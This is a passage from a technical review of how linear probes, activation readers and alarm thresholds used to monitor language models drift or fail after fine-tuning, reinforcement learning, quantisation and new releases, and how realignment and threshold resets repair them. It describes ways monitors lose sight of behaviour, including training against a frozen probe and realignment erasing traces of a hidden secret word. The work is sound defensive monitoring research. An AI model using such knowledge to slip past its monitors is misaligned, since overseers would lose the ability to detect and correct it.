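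Reinforcement learning can make probes less reliable. In the code-training run that Ravulapalli and Chadha followed, a frozen probe lost accuracy, and a newly trained one would have avoided about half of the loss. In *The Probe Went Silent*, bigsnarfdude describes research in which an honesty probe failed during ordinary training on a task, although nothing in the training rewarded the model for evading the probe.

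None of these cases is RLHF in the original sense, with a reward model trained on people's preferences. The closest is the Llama-3.1-8B chat model, which Meta trained with supervised fine-tuning followed by RLHF. The old harm probe's AUC was higher on this model than on the base model, by 0.017 on XSTest and 0.024 on OR-Bench. But Tsatsos compared only the base model and the finished chat model, so RLHF could have added to an improvement from the supervised stage or undone some of it. Separating the two effects would require applying the same frozen probe to the checkpoints from just before and after RLHF.

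## Drift during continued training and attempts to realign a frozen reader

A developer following a model during training needs a reader that works on checkpoints that don't exist yet. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (Liu, Lun and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing an adapter under these conditions. It trained readers on one pretraining checkpoint of OLMo 3 7B and applied them unchanged to later ones.

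Their readers predict whether the model will answer a benchmark question correctly before it has written anything, rather than describing its hidden states. This takes about three minutes per checkpoint, compared with about an hour to run the benchmarks. The researchers had a checkpoint answer each question eight times and trained the reader to predict the share of correct answers. The AUC, averaged over six benchmarks, measures how well a reader ranks questions the model gets right at least half the time above the rest.

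Liu and colleagues compared two designs. The first is a LoRA adapter on the model itself, like a self-report adapter, except that a final linear layer turns the last token's activation into a probability instead of a sentence. The second, the submodel reader, is a small separate transformer that takes in activations from many layers of the model. If *h*ₖ is the model's activation at layer *k* and *z*ₖ is the reader's own, the reader computes

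*z*ₖ = *F*ₖ(*z*ₖ₋₁ + *P*ₖ*h*ₖ)

Here *P*ₖ is a trained matrix that maps the activation to the reader's width, and *F*ₖ is one of the reader's layers. As with an activation reader, these weights stay fixed when the model changes. The table shows results for the readers trained at step 200,000 as the model is trained further.

| Reader | At step 200,000 | At step 800,000 | At step 1,400,000 | Final checkpoint | Fresh reader at step 1,400,000 |
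|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Submodel | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

By the final checkpoint, the LoRA reader had lost about three-fifths of its advantage over guessing. It was stale in the strict sense, because a fresh LoRA reader trained at step 1,400,000 did as well as the old one had on its own checkpoint. Even the fresh reader fell from 0.67 to 0.63 on the final checkpoint. The submodel reader lost almost nothing. The researchers tested only the submodel design on a second model, Apertus-8B, where it fell from 0.78 to 0.74.

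Liu and colleagues conclude that a LoRA reader learns corrections to particular weights, which go out of date as the weights move, while activations change more smoothly. This agrees with the layer algebra given earlier. But the two designs also differ in size and structure, and the LoRA reader was weaker from the start, so the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. Pretraining changes a model far more than a short fine-tune does, so a self-report adapter might degrade less in an ordinary update.

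The submodel reader's stability may also be less impressive than it looks. Hard questions tend to stay hard from one checkpoint to the next, so a reader could do well on later checkpoints by recognising difficult questions, without detecting much about the model. Liu and colleagues found some evidence of this when they damaged the 800,000-step checkpoint with random noise. The model's average success rate fell from 0.50 to 0.29, but the reader's prediction fell only from 0.52 to 0.46, less than a third as much. The reader still ranked the questions well, with an AUC of 0.76.

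### Fitting a map back to the source checkpoint

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto found much faster decay in very small models, with 8 layers and activations of 256 numbers. Each model learned from 120,000 short stories built from a template, so the information available at any point in a story was known exactly. In all three training runs, probes trained on a model fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps. They then did about as badly as probes moved between models that had started from different random weights, which failed in all six pairs.

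The information was still there, and Dingeto recovered it by realignment. The method starts by running the same texts through both versions of the model. For text *i*, let *h*ᵢ be the activation in the source checkpoint and *h*′ᵢ the activation in the successor. An affine map multiplies a vector by a matrix *M* and adds a constant vector *c*. Fitting one means choosing *M* and *c* to minimise

Σᵢ ‖*h*ᵢ − (*Mh*′ᵢ + *c*)‖²

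After fitting, the old probe receives *Mh*′ + *c* instead of the new activation *h*′. Fitting requires no labels, because the target for each new activation is the old activation for the same text. But the source checkpoint, or at least its activations, must still be available.

About 7,000 texts were enough to restore the probes' original accuracy in all nine cases. These seem to be the three further-trained models and the six pairs of separately trained ones, so only a third of the cases would concern continued training. The map was also easy to fit because the activations have only 256 numbers, which leaves 257 unknowns for each number in the output. With activations of 4,096 numbers, there are 4,097 unknowns for each, so an auditor needs many more texts or has to restrict the map.

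A common restriction is to allow only rotations. After subtracting each model's average activation, the best rotation comes from the singular value decomposition of a single matrix:

Σᵢ *h*ᵢ*h*′ᵢᵀ = *USV*ᵀ, which gives *R* = *UV*ᵀ

In Dingeto's models, rotation alone recovered about half of the lost accuracy. A rotation preserves lengths and angles, but training can also stretch some directions more than others. Suppose training doubles the first number in every activation. A probe with *w* = (1, −1) gives the source activations (1, 0) and (3, 2.5) scores of 1 and 0.5. In the successor, these activations become (2, 0) and (6, 2.5), and their scores become 2 and 3.5, which reverses their order. A matrix that halves the first number restores the original vectors exactly, but no rotation can, because their lengths have changed.

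To find out how complicated the change was, Dingeto fitted maps of increasing flexibility. Corrections limited to one or four directions recovered almost nothing. Nearly full recovery required non-rotational changes in 16 to 64 of the 256 directions. The analysis covered three pairs of models, and only one pair compared a model before and after further training.

### Which probes go stale, and which can be repaired

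Duan's benchmark tests the same method on larger models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. It covers twelve updates:

- five kinds of quantisation;
- three LoRA fine-tunes, on general instructions, safety, and removing personal information from text;
- the same three fine-tunes merged into the model's weights;
- a safety LoRA trained on an already quantised model.

Big drops in AUC occurred in 43.3% of combinations with separate LoRAs and 43.2% with merged ones, which supports the earlier point that merging an adapter into its own base is mostly harmless. The LoRA trained on a quantised model caused big drops most often, in 53.8% of combinations, even though quantisation alone rarely did harm.

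Results depended heavily on the property a probe detects. The figures below cover all twelve updates, including the quantised models, and "unusable" means an AUC below 0.70.

| Property | Median AUC before | Median change | Big drops | Unusable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text contains personal information | 0.85 | −0.089 | 57% | 28% |
| Prompt is harmful | 0.95 | −0.024 | 36% | 4% |
| Situation is high-stakes | 0.98 | −0.014 | 21% | 4% |
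| Prompt is unsafe, not just alarming (XSTest) | 0.99 | −0.005 | 8% | 0% |

Duan suggests that the model encodes personal information as a fine detail, along low-variance directions that fine-tuning can easily shift. Some of the updates also directly trained the model to handle text containing personal information differently.

The table helps explain why the released successors in Tsatsos's study looked so stable. Tsatsos also trained his probes on XSTest, and Duan's XSTest probes hardly changed either, so the two studies disagree less than their overall results suggest. Token position mattered in Laubrock's experiment and probably contributes here too, since Duan read only the last token of a formatted chat prompt and Tsatsos did not. In a small follow-up, Duan's probes on the model's responses lost 0.082 AUC, while those on the prompts lost 0.030.

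Dingeto's models also differ from the released ones in other ways. Their probes had to recover details such as which of twenty names a story had used, a more delicate task than telling safe prompts from unsafe ones. The models had also learned only from template stories, whereas a released successor starts from a model with long and varied pretraining, so further training may have less to reorganise. The number of training steps can't fully explain the difference, because the submodel reader of Liu and colleagues kept working through more than a million steps.

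But a frozen probe can degrade even when the model is large and has had long pretraining. The frozen probe that Ravulapalli and Chadha applied to a 7-billion-parameter model got worse at every successive checkpoint during reinforcement learning on code. An experiment that separately varied the model's size, the property being probed and the stage of training would show which matters most.

Duan also tried to predict which probes would fail before testing them on the updated model. The predictor used the type of update, the layer, the probe's original accuracy and the geometry of the source activations. For a family of updates missing from its training data, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual changes in AUC, compared with 0.58 for the best table of past averages. For a new model, the figures were 0.67 and 0.64, so the predictor added little. That comparison is weak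 because the benchmark has only two models. Still, the predictions could help a developer with many probes decide which to test first.

Duan tested repairs on 216 combinations of model, property, layer, seed and one of three fine-tuning updates. He tried five responses, from least to most demanding: leaving the probe alone, realigning the activations, recalibrating the scores, fitting a new output layer on a few labels, and retraining fully. A repair counted as successful if it recovered at least half of the lost AUC or brought the AUC above 0.70. No repair was needed for 105 combinations, and realigning the activations was enough for the other 111.

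This standard is lenient, since a probe that had fallen from 0.95 to 0.60 would count as repaired at 0.71. The typical repair was much better. Probes for personal information recovered to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 originally, and those for harmful prompts to between 0.954 and 0.958, compared with 0.951. Random rotations and maps fitted on mismatched pairs of texts made the probes worse, so the recovery depended on matching the two versions text by text. Even after a probe is realigned, its old alarm threshold can be wrong.

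### When the probe is part of the training signal

Unlike these updates, the training studied in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* rewards the model for changing the probe's score. The paper compares frozen probes, probes updated continually as the model changes, and probes retrained from scratch after each step. Training against a frozen probe improved the score but left much of the unwanted behaviour in place, while training against continually updated probes substantially improved the behaviour itself.

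Probes trained from scratch after the fine-tuning still detected the property almost as well as before, so a fresh probe is a useful check. The study didn't include realignment. A map fitted on neutral text might not correct a change that training had concentrated on the cases the probe was meant to catch.

### Connecting one reader to many models

A successor can also be treated as another model to connect to a shared reader. In *One Adapter Pair per Model*, Kim, Mun and Han (2026) built a common activation space for this purpose, training it on four models and then freezing it. Each model has an encoder that translates its activations into the common space and a decoder that translates them back. Unlike inspection adapters, these adapters don't describe the activations. Adding a new model requires training only its own encoder and decoder on unlabelled text, so the existing readers stay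 the same.

One probe for each of nine properties was trained on the four original models, then applied unchanged to OLMo-2-7B, which was added later. The average AUC was 0.959 on OLMo, compared with 0.966 on the original four. The drop was larger for social bias, where the AUC was 0.853 on OLMo and at least 0.956 on each of the original models.

Kim and colleagues also used an existing natural language autoencoder trained for Qwen2.5-7B. They translated other models' activations into Qwen's space, generated descriptions of them with the unchanged verbalizer, and used a text classifier to identify which of nine types of text each description came from. The classifier was correct 95.3% of the time for Qwen's own activations, 88% to 94% for the four original models and 84.9% for OLMo. Recognising a broad type such as mathematics or toxic language is much easier than naming a secret word, so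 these figures don't show how much detail the translation preserves.

Some models cannot join the space. Before training it, the researchers fitted a linear map from each candidate's activations to those of a Llama model and checked how often the map found the matching text among 4,096. It did so at least 90% of the time for the models they kept and at most 5% of the time for those they rejected. Successors of a connected model would probably pass this test, since ten further checkpoints, including relatives of the original models, all joined. About 10,000 text positions were enough to connect OLMo.

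Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Activation Verbalizer*, use a simpler arrangement for readers that answer questions. An input adapter turns an activation into a series of vectors that the reader can process like words in its prompt. They first train the adapter to reconstruct the original text from the activation, then train it together with a LoRA on the reader to answer questions about the text. To connect another model, they freeze that LoRA and train only a new input adapter.

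Reusing the LoRA did not reduce accuracy. On activations from Qwen3-4B, a reader whose LoRA was trained on Llama activations scored 0.347 for similarity to the correct answers, and one trained entirely on Qwen activations scored 0.344. Reuse saves less training than the word "adapter" suggests, because the default input adapter has about 241 million parameters, more than the LoRA itself. The comparison used activations from the model's first layer, where the original text is easy to recover and the model has computed very little. Zhao and colleagues asked about facts and themes in the text, not about anything the audited model had learned and was hiding.

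### A closer fit can transfer worse

Alpman and Altun (2026) found in *Train Once, Transfer Where?* that matching the activations more closely doesn't always make an old reader work better, although all these methods assume it does. They fitted maps on 600 neutral sentences, then moved linear probes between six models from four families (30 ordered pairs).

Rotation matched the sentences' activations worst, with an average cosine similarity of 0.60, but probes moved by rotation had a typical AUC of 0.88 across four tasks. Five maps more flexible than rotation, including ridge regression and small neural networks, reached cosines of 0.66 to 0.71 but AUCs of only 0.81 to 0.85. Using 20,000 sentences didn't change the ranking.

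Ridge regression shows why. It minimises the same squared error as before plus a penalty λ on large entries in *M*. If the successor's activations have total squared size *v* along some direction, the penalty multiplies that direction's contribution by

*v*/(*v* + λ)

With λ = 1, a direction with *v* = 100 keeps 99% of its contribution, while one with *v* = 0.1 keeps only 9%. Shrinking the second direction hardly affects the average error, because neutral sentences barely vary along it, but a probe may depend on it. A quarter of the directions held 97.3% of the variance in the 20,000 sentences, yet the probe for mathematics problems had 39.6% of its squared weight outside them. Ridge regression shrank the quarter with the least variance about seven times as much as the quarter with the most, whereas a rotation gives every direction the same weight.

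This seems to contradict Dingeto's finding that affine maps beat rotation. The texts used for fitting probably explain much of the difference. Dingeto fitted the maps in a small space with plenty of data, apparently from the same kind of story as the tests, so directions the probe needed would also have varied during fitting. Alpman and Altun fitted their maps on encyclopaedia-style sentences and tested them on quite different prompts. When they fitted on unlabelled text from the target tasks instead, a regression that predicted the probe's score directly did as well as rotation. They also moved probes between unrelated models, which may differ in other ways from two versions of one model.

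The choice of text therefore matters at least as much as the choice of map. Replacing the 600 sentences with a mixture of prose, code, dialogue and several languages raised the AUC of one probe for malicious instructions from 0.78 to 0.89. An auditor should fit the map on texts that resemble those the reader will be used on, including prompts that bring out the behaviour under investigation.

Transferring a probe saves little work. Alpman and Altun estimate that a transferred probe was only as good as a new one trained on between 4 and 57 labelled examples, depending on the task. They advise training a new probe whenever the original labelled texts are available. Realignment is easier to justify for activation readers, because they take far more data and computing to retrain and can develop blind spots when trained on a fine-tuned model's activations.

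Transfer also worked less well when the label described the model's behaviour instead of the prompt. One probe predicted whether a model would change its answer to agree with the user. Its AUC was 0.82 when trained on the target model and 0.62 when transferred, partly because the models often behaved differently on the same prompt, so labels from one were wrong for the other. A developer who has trained a model to be less sycophantic would have the same problem, since even a perfectly realigned probe would still predict the old model's behaviour.

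### What a realigned reader can still miss

For a linear probe, the limits of realignment follow from the algebra. Applying the old probe to a realigned activation gives

*w* · (*Mh*′ + *c*) + *b* = (*M*ᵀ*w*) · *h*′ + (*w* · *c* + *b*)

The right-hand side is another linear probe on the successor. Realignment can find a good probe without labels, but it can't recover anything that the best such probe would miss. In Ravulapalli and Chadha's experiment, a refitted probe avoided only about half of the loss, so an affine map could not be expected to do much better.

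Dingeto gives a clearer case of information becoming harder to read. An extra training objective had made selected words easy to read from the activations of Pythia-160M, a small public language model. After 2,000 steps of ordinary training without that objective, the AUC of newly trained probes had fallen from about 0.99 to 0.80, close to that of a model that had never had the extra training. Most of the drop came in the first 250 steps. An affine map could not have restored an old linear probe's performance, because even new linear probes could no longer read the words as well.

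A more serious weakness for audits is that realignment may remove what the auditor is looking for. The map learns to reproduce the activations of the source checkpoint, which didn't have the new behaviour. Suppose that fine-tuning a model to hide the word "moon" adds the same vector *t* to every activation, so that *h*′ = *h* + *t*. The best affine map then subtracts *t* from *h*′. It fits perfectly, but the reader receives the original model's activations, with no trace of "moon".

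Narrow fine-tunes leave a nearly constant trace in a model's activations, and activation oracles have found secret words in activations without realignment. Rotation can remove this trace when it starts by subtracting each model's average activation, and the common space of Kim and colleagues probably can too, since it also removes each model's average. None of these experiments tested whether a realigned reader can still find a behaviour that the successor has newly learned. Until one does, an auditor would do better to give an activation reader both the original and realigned versions of each activation. The realigned version should help with properties the source checkpoint already represented, and the original is more likely to keep evidence of what has changed.

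Realigning a self-report adapter would be harder still. Because the adapter works inside the model, each adapted layer would need one map for its incoming activations and another to translate its output back into the successor's coordinates. A map that made the activations resemble the source checkpoint's would also remove much of the drift that such an adapter relies on, leaving it little to report except what the source checkpoint was like.

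## Alarm thresholds after public model updates

Duan counted a realigned probe as repaired once its ranking had recovered, but a probe that blocks prompts also needs a correct threshold, *T*. If the user sets *T* so that 1% of 1,000 harmless prompts reach it, *T* lies near the tenth-highest score, so it depends on a few extreme prompts. As in the earlier worked examples, an update that shifts all the scores can make *T* wrong without changing the AUC.

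Shire and Kim measured how often this happens in 16 public updates of open models with up to 9 billion weights. For each update, they trained linear probes on the older model with 3,200 prompts, half of them harmful, and set *T* for a 1% false-positive rate. They then applied the probes and threshold unchanged to the newer model. They repeated the test for two of the updates with a second set of prompts, giving 18 test cases. In each case, they randomly split the harmless prompts 1,000 times, using one part to set *T* and the other to test it.

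In the first phase, the false-positive rate at least doubled in 8 of 9 cases. In the second phase, it at least doubled in 2 of 9 cases and fell by more than half in one. The AUC never changed by more than 0.0058, and none of the probes was stale by Duan's criteria. The table shows half of the cases.

| Phase | Update | False-positive rate multiplied by | Harmful prompts flagged, before and after | AUC, before and after |
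|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mistral-7B, base to chat | 17.4 | 39.6%, 79.1% | 0.917, 0.911 |
| 1 | Gemma-2-9B, base to chat | 6.8 | 41.3%, 68.1% | 0.920, 0.921 |
| 1 | Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | 3.2 | 42.0%, 57.0% | 0.916, 0.916 |
| 1 | Llama-3.1-8B, base to chat | 2.2 | 41.1%, 53.5% | 0.917, 0.921 |
| 1 | Qwen2.5-7B, base to chat | 1.6 | 37.1%, 42.7% | 0.909, 0.913 |
| 2 | OLMo-2-7B, base to supervised | 5.9 | 71.0%, 89.8% | 0.973, 0.976 |
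| 2 | Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both chat | 2.3 | 77.3%, 83.9% | 0.981, 0.981 |
| 2 | OLMo-2-7B, supervised to DPO | 1.05 | 82.9%, 83.7% | 0.986, 0.986 |
| 2 | Mistral-7B chat, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 73.8%, 36.5% | 0.978, 0.973 |

In the first row, the average false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The table's ratio is slightly higher than the ratio of these two averages because the table averages the ratios from the random splits.) A service that receives a million harmless prompts a day would go from about 10,000 false alarms a day to about 151,000.

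If the scores were normally distributed, that rise would correspond to harmless prompts' scores increasing by about 1.3 of that group's standard deviations. The rise in detection from 39.6% to 79.1% would correspond to harmful prompts' scores increasing by about 1.1 of their group's standard deviations. Because the two shifts were similar, the ranking of harmful prompts relative to harmless ones hardly changed. In the last row, both groups' scores fell by nearly one standard deviation, and the alarm detected half as many harmful prompts.

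Detection improved in all ten cases where false alarms at least doubled, so a developer who tested only harmful prompts after such an update would conclude that the alarm had got better.

### Differences between the two phases

The first phase looks much worse than the second, but the phases differ in more than the kind of update. In the first phase, all the updates start from a base model, and both models read plain text with no chat format. In the second, most updates start from a model that already follows instructions, chat models read prompts in their usual format, and the probe averages only over the user's message. Shire and Kim also used a different prompt collection in each phase, and only in the second did they choose the updates by a rule fixed in advance.

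The prompt format matters even within the second phase. In three of that phase's updates, including both where the rate doubled, the text around the user's message changed along with the weights. When Shire and Kim instead read activations from the last token of the formatted prompt, the rate no longer doubled after any update, and the alarm fired too rarely after two of those three. They also reselected the layer for this test, so token position may not be the only reason for the difference.

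The Mistral fine-tunes mentioned earlier give a cleaner comparison, since they all started from one model and differed only in training text and length of training. After 25 steps on the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, the false-positive rate in a typical layer was off target by a factor of about 10, compared with 1.6 after 25 steps on general instructions. After 100 steps, the factors were 4.6 for the safety data and 1.4 for general instructions. A short safety fine-tune can therefore disturb a threshold more than a longer one.

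### Results at a 5% target

A threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate is very sensitive to sampling noise because so few harmless prompts score above it. With 1,000 prompts, the measured rate has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points, nearly a third of the target. In four of the ten cases where the rate doubled, the range over random splits included increases of less than double. In a stricter test on seven first-phase updates, only Mistral and Gemma missed the 1% target by clearly more than the older model did.

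At a 5% target, the rate doubled in 5 of the 18 cases and fell by more than half in one. The looser target made the changes proportionally smaller but easier to distinguish from noise, so the same stricter test detected a change in six of the seven updates instead of two.

Shire and Kim describe an anonymous submission, *The base case* (2026), that had similar findings and also used a 5% target for the false-positive rate. It moved probes between the base and post-trained checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-8B, and on to fine-tunes of the final versions. Rankings held, but the false-positive rate drifted from its target. Updates to a post-trained model caused less drift than updates to a base model.

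The later training stages that Shire and Kim tested fit this pattern. In OLMo-2 and Tulu 3, a post-trained Llama, moving from supervised fine-tuning to DPO, and from DPO to the final model, multiplied the 5% rate by 0.63 to 1.05. The update from version 0.1 to 0.2 of Mistral's chat model is a clear exception. It started from a post-trained model but cut the 5% rate to about a ninth of its previous value. The update also changed how the model handles word order and long texts, and Shire and Kim could not separate the effects of those changes from the effect of the new weights.

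These results support the earlier advice to train a reader on a supervised checkpoint, at least if its threshold has to last. But according to its subtitle, *The base case* found that later training does the least harm to safety probes fitted before any post-training. The two findings are compatible if base-model probes best preserve their ranking of inputs but need a new threshold after the first round of post-training. The best starting point would then depend on whether the user can reset the threshold.

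### How far mean and spread explain the change

Shire and Kim tested whether the changed rates follow from two numbers, the mean and the standard deviation of the harmless scores. If these are μ₀ and σ₀ before an update and μ₁ and σ₁ after it, each old score *s* becomes

μ₁ + (*s* − μ₀)σ₁/σ₀

They then counted how many of these converted scores reached the old *T*. Since the conversion starts from real scores, it keeps the shape of their upper tail and doesn't assume a normal distribution.

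As noted earlier, this calculation estimated the rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 57 of the second phase's 63 combinations of update and layer. Using the shift alone, with the spread unchanged, did so in 46. Many combinations were easy to predict because their rates had hardly changed. Among the 22 where the rate had changed by more than a factor of 1.5, the full calculation's estimate was within that factor of the actual rate in 17, and the estimate from the shift alone in 9.

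The calculation uses scores from the updated model, so it can explain a change but not forecast one. Still, it suggests that most of these probes needed a new threshold rather than new coefficients. Probes refitted on the newer models typically had an AUC within 0.01 of the old probe's, which supports the same conclusion.

### Checks that need no new labels

A user who has kept the harmless prompts that set *T* can run them through the updated model. Shire and Kim's check estimates the change in the false-positive rate from the mean and spread of those prompts' scores, this time with the normal tail formula:

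*G* = [1 − Φ((*T* − μ₁)/σ₁)] / [1 − Φ((*T* − μ₀)/σ₀)]

The check raises a warning if *G* is at least 2 or at most 0.5. In the earlier theoretical example, a rise of one standard deviation with a 1% target gives a *G* of about 9.

They compared it with three other checks on 156 combinations of test case and layer from the first phase. They counted a combination as damaged if its false-positive rate on separate harmless prompts doubled or halved, as it did in about 103 of them. The AUC rule warns if the probe meets either of Duan's criteria, a big drop or an unusable AUC. The last check in the table is a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for any change in the distribution of scores.

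| Check | Damaged combinations flagged | Undamaged combinations cleared |
|---|---|---|
| AUC rule | 1.9% | 100% |
| Estimated false-positive rate | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Direct count of stored prompts above *T* | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Any change in the scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |

The AUC rule flagged only two combinations. A developer who relied on Duan's criteria would have missed nearly all of the failures, though this is not a flaw in the criteria, which Duan designed to detect lost ranking. Counting the alarms directly worked about as well as estimating them and is simpler. The exact percentages may not hold elsewhere, because the combinations come from only seven updates and most of them were damaged.

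Comparing activations would not have helped either. Llama-3 and Llama-3.1 had activation similarity of at least 0.993 in every layer, on a standard measure where 1 is a perfect match, yet the false-positive rate tripled from the first model to the second.

### Re-setting the threshold

The simplest repair is to score the stored harmless prompts on the updated model and choose a new *T* that 1% of them reach. This only requires running 1,000 prompts once and leaves the probe unchanged. Shire and Kim compared this repair with several alternatives in the nine first-phase cases.

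| Repair | False-positive rate, as a multiple of its target |
|---|---|
| New threshold from stored harmless prompts | 0.98 to 1.02 |
| New threshold from fresh harmless prompts | 0.96 to 1.02 |
| Old threshold's rank carried over in live traffic | 0.98 to 1.09 |
| The same, if harmful traffic rises from 1% to 5% | 0.12 to 0.31 |
| Activations rescaled using a balanced set of prompts | 1.01 to 1.71 |
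| Activations rescaled using live traffic | 4.7 to 24.4 |

Using live traffic requires no stored prompts, but its composition affects the result. If more users send harmful prompts, these fill the top ranks and raise the threshold, so the alarm misses more of them. Live traffic also affects rescaling. The probe was trained on activations centred on an equal mixture of harmful and harmless prompts, so centring them on traffic that is 99% harmless moves ordinary prompts to where that mixture used to be and raises their scores.

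A new threshold restores the false-positive rate but doesn't guarantee the old detection rate. For Mistral, the share of harmful prompts flagged fell from 39.6% before the update to 35.1% with the new threshold. For other models, it stayed close to its old level or rose. Resetting the threshold also worked in all nine cases when a small neural network replaced the linear probe.

Realignment was much less reliable. Shire and Kim fitted the maps on the stored harmless prompts and kept the old threshold. With ridge regression, the false-positive rate stayed more than a factor of 1.5 from its target in all 27 cases, which comprised nine from the first phase, nine from the second and nine of their own fine-tunes. With a rotation, it missed by that much in six, four and three of these cases, respectively. A map can fit typical activations well and still misplace the few extreme scores that determine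 the false-positive rate.

Duan recommends revalidating activation monitors after every fine-tune, with realignment as the default repair. That advice still holds for a probe that ranks transcripts. If the probe is used as an alarm, its user should also count false positives after realigning it and probably set a new threshold.

### Which harmless prompts to use

*The base case* re-set the threshold by choosing a new one that matched the old one's decisions on harmless inputs. This restored the false-positive rate only when those inputs came from the same population as the inputs used to validate the original threshold. Both of Shire and Kim's sets of harmless prompts met this condition, so their nearly perfect results show how well re-setting works under favourable circumstances.

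Even without a model update, a threshold can be unreliable if it was set on prompts that differ from those of real users. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) used 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection, to set thresholds for detectors of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training). On real users' prompts, the false-positive rate exceeded its 5% target in 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model, because Dolly's prompts scored lower than real ones. Thresholds set on one collection of real conversations and applied to another kept the rate closer to the target, but did not match it exactly.

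An update can also raise false alarms more for some kinds of harmless prompts than for others. When Phi-3-mini became Phi-3.5-mini, Shire and Kim's alarm flagged ordinary harmless prompts 1.2 times as often as before, but it flagged XSTest's safe but dangerous-sounding prompts 2.2 times as often. A developer whose users ask about security or medicine should therefore include harmless questions on those topics among the stored prompts and count false alarms on them separately.

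The number of prompts used to set the threshold also matters. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) reset a probe's threshold on fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B using only 100 harmless prompts. The target false-alarm rate was 5%, and the rates on other harmless prompts ranged from 4% to 9%. With a threshold set on 100 prompts, chance alone gives the false-alarm rate a standard error of about two percentage points.

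*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) calculates how many harmless cases are needed to support a limit on the false-alarm rate with 95% confidence. If the threshold is set just above the highest of *n* independent harmless scores, more than 5% of harmless cases can exceed it only if all *n* scores missed the top 5%. The probability of that is at most 0.95ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at *n* = 59. A 5% limit therefore requires at least 59 cases, and a 1% limit requires 299. Meeting these minimums does not ensure that the alarm still detects anything harmful.

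### What developers do at a new release

At least one large developer, Google DeepMind, uses probes of this kind in a product. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes its work on probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and says the findings informed the probes now running in Gemini.

They choose the threshold that gives the lowest weighted average of error rates on validation prompts, rather than fixing a false-positive rate in advance. False alarms on ordinary traffic have a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on harmless security questions 2. The probe they selected flagged 0.7% of short ordinary prompts and 6.7% of short harmless security questions, and missed 8.6% of short, direct attacks. Because false alarms on ordinary traffic carry so much weight, an increase in them like Mistral's would defeat the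 purpose of the threshold.

Their main tests cover changes in the prompts, such as longer texts and multi-turn conversations, while the model stays the same. They don't measure how a new Gemini release would affect an old threshold. Shire and Kim say their study assumes that the model is replaced while the probe stays frozen, and they make no claim about any deployed system. A developer would avoid the problem by training a new probe and setting a new threshold for every release.

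Kramár and colleagues also tested a two-stage design that might soften the effects of an update. The probe decides the clear cases and passes uncertain ones, about 8% in one setting, to a language model that reads the text. If an update raised all the scores, many of the extra false alarms would go to the language model, so fewer users would be wrongly blocked, but the extra model calls would cost money. If an update lowered the scores, some harmful prompts would fall below the uncertain range and the language model would never see them. A sudden change in the share of prompts passed to the language model would be an early sign of either problem.

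Some published methods make recalibration part of each release. Shire and Kim cite *Full-Range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (2026), in which Berlin recalibrates a security detector on harmless cases whenever a new version comes out, so that a given threshold keeps the same false-positive rate. In that case the detector is the model being retrained, but the same routine would suit a frozen probe on an updated language model.

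### False reports as the counterpart of false alarms

Further training can also change how readily a report-writing inspection adapter reports a behaviour rather than an ordinary assistant, even though the adapter has no *T*. Suppose an update makes "I have no unusual habits" less probable and leaves the relative probabilities of all other reports unchanged. The adapter would still give true habits higher probability than false ones, but it would report habits in more models that have none. Its share of correct reports on model organisms would rise, just as detection rose in the cases where false alarms doubled. A higher success rate on a successor model therefore doesn't prove that the adapter still works.

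To detect this, an auditor has to count false reports on control models without implanted behaviours, before and after the update. The unmodified source checkpoint is the natural control before the update. The unmodified successor can serve as the control afterwards, but it is also the model under audit and may have acquired real habits. The auditor would therefore have to test each reported habit in the successor's behaviour and count as false only those that don't appear.

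Kutsyk and Zieliński had only one control, which is also too few to estimate the rate of false reports. A hundred answers from the same model are not independent cases, since they share whatever peculiarity of that model misleads the adapter. To limit false reports to 5% of clean models, the auditor needs at least 59 independent clean models, by the calculation above.

The count is easier to make for activation readers that answer questions about particular texts, because each text can serve as a case. If the question has a yes-or-no answer, the difference between the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no" is a score like a probe's. The auditor can store texts for which the right answer is "no", run them through the updated model, and reset the threshold at which a "yes" counts as a finding.
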